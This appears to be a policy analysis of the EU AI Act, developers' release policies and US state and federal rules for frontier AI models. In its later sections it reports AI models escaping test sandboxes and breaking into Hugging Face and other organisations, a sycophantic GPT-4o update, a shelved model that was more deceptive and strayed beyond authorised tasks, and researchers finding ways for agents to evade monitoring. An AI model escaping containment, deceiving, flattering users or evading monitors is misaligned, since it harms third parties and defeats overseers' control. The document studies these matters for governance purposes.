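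The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have needed such a decision. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

The Commission expects the capabilities of the "most advanced" models to increase over time, so the baseline for this category rises with them. A developer that trains a model in 2028 with the capabilities of the best models of 2026 could argue that the model falls outside the category. Better defences in society might make the model less dangerous by then, but the developer would not have to show that.

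The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on these duties wanted the category to stay narrow. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the code for about 5 to 15 companies, and warn that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. A small regulator would struggle to supervise that many closely. But if it drops each model from the category once better ones appear, it will not monitor the combined risk from many models slightly behind the frontier.

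### Release without permission

The Act leaves the details of risk assessment to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out one way for developers to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies, though signing is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

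Before release, a developer that follows the Code carries out a full assessment in these steps:

1. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could occur, and estimating the probability and severity of that harm.
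3. It decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
4. If the risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

The developer may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, and it must allow a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail. Inconclusive evidence should therefore count against release. If tests put the probability of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%, as in the earlier example, and the developer's limit is 1%, it would have to add safeguards or withhold the model.

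But the developer also chooses the limit. It must define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on capabilities, and justify them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Its risk estimates can be ratings such as "moderate" instead of numbers. One developer could accept a model that another would reject on the same evidence, and a model could become considerably more dangerous and still be rated "moderate".

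Outside evaluators provide some check on the developer's judgement. The Code requires a developer to involve them unless the model qualifies for the lighter treatment of similar models, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days would count as a search. If the search fails, the developer must take the additional uncertainty into account.

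The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office in a model report, which is due by the time of release. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the developer provides an interim report without delay. The Office may therefore first read a developer's case for safety when people are already using the model. By contrast, the American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA 60 days to object before a company could start selling a drug.

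In Prakken and Sartor's terms, the developer has the burden of production because it must supply evidence about its model, but it does not have to persuade anyone else before release. If the AI Office is still unsure after reading the report, the model stays on the market unless the Commission intervenes.

### When a developer must assess a model again

A developer must update its report, and carry out another full assessment, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. The examples Samwald and colleagues give include:

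- the model has gained new capabilities through further training, new tools or more computing per task;
- people are using it in materially different ways, or have built it into different products;
- it, or a similar model, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- better tests have become available, or the old ones have turned out to be misleading.

If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after discovering the problem.

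These triggers are broader than those for drugs and medical devices, and they cover several changes that don't alter a model's weights. A price cut that doubled a model's use could require a new assessment, as could letting the model install software it could previously only suggest. The weak point is the word "materially", because the developer decides whether a change meets that standard and might judge each of five small upgrades immaterial even if their combined effect is material.

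The Code has two further checks that could catch a gradual increase. Developers must run lighter tests at intervals they choose, based for example on time, training compute or the number of users. They must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. A fixed date is useful because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem, but the first exception means developers need not send an update when the only change is that many more people use the model.

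### "Similarly safe or safer" models

The Code reduces a developer's work if a model resembles one that has already been assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, gives the example of a developer that trains three models at once, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that Opus, the most capable, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them. This is sensible, because a weaker model with the same safeguards will rarely create a danger that the stronger one doesn't.

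The older model in the comparison is a "safe reference model". It must meet three conditions:

1. The developer released it before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment, its risks were found acceptable, and the AI Office has its report.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full assessment would require, including the weights.
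3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three more:

1. The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that do not materially increase the risk.
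3. There are no known differences between the models, or other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in risk.

The developer must also allow a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information. These conditions apply to each risk separately, so a model could meet them for manipulation but not for cyberattacks.

The developer of a qualifying model does not have to use outside evaluators for that risk or give outsiders free access to study the model after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can skip the six-month updates and does not have to publish a summary of the model report. The developer must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and give the AI Office an explanation of the comparison.

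The route resembles 510(k) clearance for medical devices, but differs from it in several ways.

| | Medical devices (510(k)) | AI models under the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who accepts the comparison | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which sends its reasoning to the AI Office |
| Older products that can serve as baselines without a full review | Devices sold before 28 May 1976 | Models released before 10 July 2025 |
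| Newer products that can serve as baselines | Cleared devices, including those cleared by comparison | Models that have completed a full assessment |
| Differences allowed | New technology, if it raises no different questions of safety and the device is as safe and effective | Changes that create no materially different danger and no material increase in risk |
| Length of a chain | Unlimited; 95 devices over five decades for the ASR XL hip | Probably one comparison |
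| If the baseline proves unsafe | A maker may still be able to cite a device that another company voluntarily recalled | The developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped |

The exemption for older models probably matters less than the one for older devices did. Some devices from before 1976 stayed useful as predicates for decades, but a frontier model of late 2026 scores too far above any model from before July 2025 to pass as similar. Developers of smaller models could use the exemption for longer.

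### How long a chain can become

The Code does not state outright whether a model that qualified by comparison can become the reference for the next one. The stricter reading, that it cannot, seems better. A newer reference model must have completed the full assessment, and Samwald and colleagues describe a model that qualified by comparison as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which means it has not completed it.

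A developer could reply that the Code waives outside evaluation for similar models, so a model that met every requirement the Code applied to it has completed the process. If the AI Office accepted this argument, a chain of similar models could grow indefinitely without another outside evaluation.

The difference matters when risk rises in small steps. In the earlier series of upgrades, the probability of catastrophe starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points each time, an increase the developer might treat as immaterial. On the stricter reading, the second upgrade would then lose its exemptions because it is 0.4 points above the reference model. On the looser reading, each upgrade is compared with the last, so all five could keep their exemptions while the probability rose to 1.1%.

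Even on the stricter reading, the second upgrade can become a reference model once it has passed a full assessment, much as a newly cleared device becomes the baseline for later changes. But the full assessment requires the model's total risk to be acceptable, while 510(k) requires only that a device be about as safe as its predicate, so a developer with a sensible risk limit would eventually have to stop or add safeguards.

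That depends on the benchmarks detecting the increase. If a reference model already scores close to 100%, a much better successor will score about the same. Anthropic reported this problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached the top of most of the company's automated tests for AI research and development. The Code requires developers to use state-of-the-art benchmarks, but this helps only if harder ones exist.

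Developers can also use different reference models for different risks, because the conditions don't require a single one. A new model might match one predecessor's knowledge of biology and another's ability to work alone for days, even though no earlier model combined the two. The first condition should catch this if the developer thinks of the combination when considering how the model could cause harm. Makers of metal-on-metal hips could likewise cite separate predicates for separate parts.

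The Code uses a different baseline for cybersecurity. A developer does not have to protect a model's weights if anyone can download a more capable model. Guarding the weights would achieve little, because a thief could get a better model legally. However, this means that when someone publishes a stronger model, developers of less capable ones no longer have to protect their weights.

### When a modified model counts as new

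The European Commission's guidelines treat any development that the original developer does after the main training run, before or after release, as part of the same model. The Commission explains that developers often compress models, merge their weights or train one on another's answers, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) states that this work never creates a new model.

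The original developer can't make a substantial modification, meaning one that creates a new model for review. If Claude Fable 5.2 came from the same main training run as Fable 5, the Commission considers the two one model, despite the difference in capability. The upgrade is still covered, because the duty to assess risk continues throughout the model's life, and under the Code a material improvement is grounds for a new assessment. The drawback is that releasing an upgrade as a new product does not in itself trigger a new assessment, so the developer has to recognise that the change is material.

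A company that modifies someone else's model can become the "provider" of a new model, meaning the company responsible for it under the Act. The Commission considers it the provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. For an original trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

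A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission and take on the duties for such models. The Commission expects this to happen only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*.

The Commission made the threshold relative because the same additional training takes more computing power on a larger model. It also reasoned that the original developer could not foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This implies that the original developer should anticipate smaller modifications, and the Code requires safeguards that can withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning.

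The amount of computing used to modify a model is an even worse measure of danger than the number of edits in a plant's DNA. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals can take far less than 1% of the computing used to train the original, whereas a company could use half as much computing as the original training to teach the model Finnish law. If five companies modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computing, their changes would add up to 150% of it, but no single company would have reached the one-third threshold. The Commission could still decide that one of them had changed the model significantly, because the threshold is only indicative. The guidelines don't bind developers either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

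### The Commission's powers and the first investigations

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the AI Office can now ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. According to Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, the office can also get access to a model and run independent evaluations. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

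These powers require staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit, with higher pay and faster hiring. Because releases don't wait for the AI Office, a staff shortage makes its reviews late or superficial.

The Commission also depends on companies for information. In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares says OpenAI failed to submit a report the Act required. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved, but a regulator may not know a report is missing until it hears about the incident from someone else.

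The first investigations concern other incidents during testing. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office's first round of requests went to more than 30 companies and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

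On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any investigations, and a spokesperson had confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

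### Does the Act cover tests before release?

The outcome of the investigations may depend on an exemption for research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore does not cover testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market. He says experts have not agreed on what the AI Office may do about a model before its release.

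The Commission holds that the duties run from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. The Act gives this view some support. A developer must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training, and this requirement would make little sense if the Act applied to models only after release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

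One way to reconcile the two is to apply the duties to a model's development only if the model eventually reaches the market. A developer would then have to assess risks during testing whenever it planned a release. But the duties would not cover a model too dangerous to release, even if it broke into other companies' systems during a test.

The Commission's definition of a model could narrow the exemption further. Under its guidelines, an unreleased upgrade and a model already on the market count as one model if they come from the same main training run. The exemption for research before release would then arguably not cover a developer's tests of the upgrade. This argument would not work for a model from a new training run, where the largest jumps in capability are likely.

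Internal deployment raises a similar problem. The guidelines treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work that is essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. This might include a model that writes the code for a company's public chatbot, but probably not one that only helps researchers design its successor. A mistake or sabotage in that research could still affect every later model.

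Even if the Act does cover these tests, ordering a company to withdraw a model would do little if the model was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require instead, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

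## Developers' release policies and the state laws behind them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, but none requires a developer to get permission before a release. As in the EU, the developer decides, mostly by following a policy it wrote itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish such a policy. Each company lists a few dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and plans stronger safeguards for models that reach a certain level of capability, called a threshold.

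The idea dates from 2023. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR to develop the idea, one aim was to make companies work on safety more urgently. A company that had promised not to train a model with a certain ability until certain protections were in place would have to build them quickly or fall behind.

### When a model needs a full assessment

The first versions of all three policies tied testing to "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for the efficiency of its algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power and algorithms 1.5 times as efficient has three times the effective compute. All three companies have since dropped this trigger.

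| Developer | Earlier trigger for testing | Current trigger for a full assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements (2024 version) | A report on all public models every three to six months, plus a separate analysis of any "significantly more capable" model |
| OpenAI | A rise of more than twofold in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough (2023 version) | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address |
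| Google DeepMind | A sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress (2024 version) | The first external release, and later versions if they are materially more capable and could undermine the case for accepting the risk |

Anthropic's 2024 rule compared each model with the last one the company had fully assessed, so small increases added up. A threefold increase in effective compute would not have triggered an assessment, but a second threefold increase would have, because the total increase would then have been ninefold.

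The companies had reasons to abandon these numbers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes that newer reasoning methods can unlock capabilities with less training than before, which makes computing power a worse guide. Anthropic originally required tests every three months, but found that the deadline led its teams to prioritize the frequency of tests over their quality.

But a number also makes a breach easy to recognise. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of policy changes that it once finished a round of tests three days late. Nobody could establish such a short delay if the policy required tests only when a model had become "significantly more capable".

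The regular reports partly make up for this. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each report to cover every publicly available model and assess the overall risk. A report should therefore capture risk that has grown through wider use or a series of small upgrades, although it may come months after the releases. Between reports, a new public model needs its own analysis only if Anthropic judges it significantly more capable than every model for which the company has already published a risk analysis.

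OpenAI's framework covers, for example, every frontier model the company plans to release, major changes such as publishing a model's weights, and incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, decides unclear cases. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, but had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

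Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares a later version of a model with the last version the company fully assessed, so small gains add up, as they do under the American rule for modified medical devices. The framework requires another full assessment only if the company believes that a gain in capability could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risk.

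### What evidence allows a release

OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model, using warning levels it has set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, can ask for deeper tests, and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A model with "High" capability could, for example, help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability could create a new kind of danger, and also needs safeguards during development.

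*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, objects that the framework isn't much of a commitment because it doesn't say how confident OpenAI must be in these safeguards. The objection seems fair, since one executive might consider a risk "sufficiently" minimised at 80% confidence and another only at 99.9%, and both would be following the policy.

Google DeepMind accepts the risk of any model that reaches none of its thresholds. If a model reaches one, safeguards must reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and the more serious thresholds also require a safety case. If tests miss a dangerous capability, the company treats the model as if it lacked that capability. To reduce this problem, it sets "alert thresholds" designed to give warning before a model reaches the actual threshold.

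Anthropic has changed its rule the most. In May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a release only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The current policy, rewritten in February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The demand for a strong argument that a model is safe now appears mostly in the recommendations. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

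Anthropic must now explain in each risk report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The company still promises to delay in two situations. One is when it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research but has no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

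GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about these constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The change also affects the burden of proof. Anthropic previously had to add safeguards if it could not show that a model was far enough from a threshold. Now its executives weigh weak evidence against benefits that the company shares in.

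All three policies also take competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, find that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. At Anthropic, the board and an independent trust must approve a risk report if comparisons with competitors play a major part in the decision to go ahead. These checks are useful, but the standard for release can still shift with what competitors do.

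### Ruling danger out

A developer can add safeguards once its tests show that a model is dangerous, or it can add them unless the tests rule danger out. The two standards differ only when the evidence is unclear, because the second still requires safeguards in that case.

Anthropic applied the second standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025), the company explained that it had not determined whether the model passed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

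In one test, participants tried to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Opus 4 and some with only the internet. According to the model's system card, those with Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had estimated that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8, but too close to it for a small trial to establish whether the risk was acceptable. Anthropic released the model with filters against weapons-related requests and stronger protection for its weights.

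OpenAI did something similar with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It tightened security, began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company that the model did reach the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion, Astra would have gone without the additional protections for 25 days.

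The second standard is not always a firm duty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal obligations, says the company has treated doubtful models as over the threshold "out of an abundance of caution". Google DeepMind builds the standard into one of its thresholds, which a model reaches if, without additional safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

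Ruling out danger gets harder as models improve. When Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that this required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

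Two weeks later, the rewritten policy took effect. A model now counts as "highly capable", which brings the strictest duties, only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Previously, those duties also applied when Anthropic was unsure. When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it still treats the model as if it has, as it did with Mythos 5.1.

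Anthropic also narrowed the research threshold in July. If AI tools make a company's research much faster, but other obstacles grow and the overall pace of progress stays the same, that alone would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect accelerating progress. That is a reasonable definition of runaway progress, but it means a model's contribution to research could grow for a long time without triggering the duties. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost would still cross the threshold.

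### GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model". Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's safety systems, later said that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways to interact with it and was less intelligent than OpenAI's o3.

Whether GPT-4.1 was a small upgrade depends on the baseline. It solved about 55% of the problems on a standard programming test, compared with 33% for GPT-4o and 49% for o3-mini, the best earlier OpenAI model in the company's published comparison. But o3, released two days later, scored 69%, and OpenAI did publish a safety report for it. GPT-4.1 therefore probably added little risk. Without a report, though, outsiders had to trust OpenAI's judgment, and a company that always has a stronger model nearly ready could use the same reasoning to skip reports for many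 releases.

Eleven days later, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most ChatGPT users. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed bad ideas and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. OpenAI afterwards promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

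The *Preparedness Framework* would probably not have caught the problem, because sycophancy does not make a model better at hacking or weapons design. OpenAI had removed the closest category, persuasion, ten days before the rollout ended. Yet about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a small change in its behaviour could affect many of them at once.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards for alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

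This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold itself to a burden of proof at real commercial cost. But the published framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and none for honesty, so outsiders could not have predicted the decision. They also can't tell how far the model fell short or how much GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, improved on it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

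Outside reviewers can test a developer's reasoning if they see enough of it. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. METR examined that claim and published its findings on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

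METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

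The doubt about detection greatly affects how much a result of "low risk" should reassure a reader. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and the company's methods give a result of "low" in 90% of cases where the risk is low. If they also give that result in 60% of cases where the risk is high, a "low" result reduces the reader's estimate only to about 14%. If they made that mistake in only 10% of cases, the estimate would fall to about 3%.

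The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities also gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic anticipates this in its policy, and expects the case for safety to rely at first on what models can't do and later on monitoring and evidence about their behaviour. METR's criticism concerns this later evidence.

Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to unpublished material. Its policy requires a full external review only when a report on a "highly capable" model omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions, or when the company's trust requests one. The reviewer can publish its disagreements but can't stop a release. OpenAI has since begun its own trial, in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its models and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, November).

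### Models that never leave the company

A rule about releases does not cover a model that its developer uses only internally, but such a model can still do harm. In an incident described in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

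OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). This is a general problem with capability triggers, because a developer that underestimates a model will also omit the precautions that depend on the estimate. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for all its most capable models. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed, which gives a developer under competitive pressure a reason to limit it.

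METR also reported in October on the system that OpenAI had used in July to monitor its internal AI agents. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, tested it for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring reinforcement learning when the test began. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

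The three policies cover internal deployment to different degrees. OpenAI's framework covers important internal agents that substantially advance the frontier. Google DeepMind reviews high-risk internal uses in advance if a model might escape human control or speed up AI research, but it doesn't require safeguards against misuse until external release. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, and it may be using the model throughout that time.

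OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, goes further and argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the burden of proof to the point where the Hugging Face incident began, but OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 turn some of these voluntary practices into legal duties, though Congress may override the state laws. The laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially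 modified frontier model.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, written before Illinois' governor signed SB 315, compares the laws. They differ mainly in enforcement.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
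| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required |

California can also fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. This gives the framework legal force, but it gives developers a reason to word it vaguely. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies can keep their more ambitious promises in other documents. OpenAI's framework for California is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the *Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic likewise handles the state's requirements in a separate document, so violating either company's voluntary policy would not necessarily break the law.

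The laws let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence is enough, and no state official has to agree before the release. California's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, count computing power cumulatively. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and then improves it in five rounds of 10²⁵ each, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model becomes a frontier model. But the definitions don't specify what makes a modification substantial, so the developer can treat each further round as too small to need a report.

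OpenAI's releases show gaps in the reporting requirement. A model like GPT-4.1 would need a report only if it took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and developers often keep their training compute secret. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter users would need a report only if OpenAI considered it substantial, and flattery is far from the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. GPT-6.1 Astra needed no public report because the requirement applies only when a developer deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to third parties. California does require large developers to cover the risk from internal use in their frameworks and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments.

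Incident reporting has a similar gap. Most kinds of critical safety incident in California's law involve death, injury or catastrophic damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in was a clear warning, but it would count only if it met that description.

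The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. METR's work partly supports this, because METR could criticise Anthropic's argument only after Anthropic had written it down. But METR's opinion of the company's monitoring depended on examples missing from the public version, and these laws guarantee most readers only public reports, though Illinois' auditors may be able to see more.

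### The bar on unreasonable risk

Legislators in California and New York first tried to limit how much risk a model could pose. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling such harm. The ban would also have covered a company's internal use of a model for anything beyond training and evaluation.

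Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model would be used in high-risk settings. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which does not prohibit developers from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025 as part of the RAISE Act. The original bill would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to that of California's law.

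A ban on unreasonable risk applies to a model's total risk, not just the risk added by the latest upgrade. In the earlier series of five upgrades, the expected loss ended up larger than the benefit, so a court could find the risk unreasonable even if every upgrade had looked minor.

Under SB 1047, the state would have had to prove that a model was dangerous, so a model with inconclusive test results would have stayed on the market. The bill partly avoided this problem by also requiring developers to take reasonable care, write a safety protocol and follow it. The state could have proved that a company skipped its own tests without proving how dangerous the model was.

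## Federal review and bills in the United States

In June 2026 the federal government took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, which no state could have done under its law on frontier models. Congress had passed no law requiring review of AI models before release, so the government used an executive order, export controls and requests to individual companies. By autumn critics were calling the result a licensing system. Members of Congress have since proposed several replacements, which differ sharply in who would carry the burden of proof.

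### From voluntary review to "de facto" licensing

Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June, offered developers a federal review of up to 30 days before they released a new frontier model. The reviews were voluntary (Roll Call, 2026), and the order disclaimed any intention to license AI models.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released that month. Export controls normally restrict which foreign customers may receive a technology, but these took the models off the market. Fable 5 was on general release again by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. For those few weeks, Anthropic needed the government's permission to sell the models, whereas previously it could sell them unless the government objected.

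OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and the government cleared it for a broad launch in July. OpenAI could formally have refused to wait, but refusing would have been risky because the government had already shown what it could do to a model it objected to.

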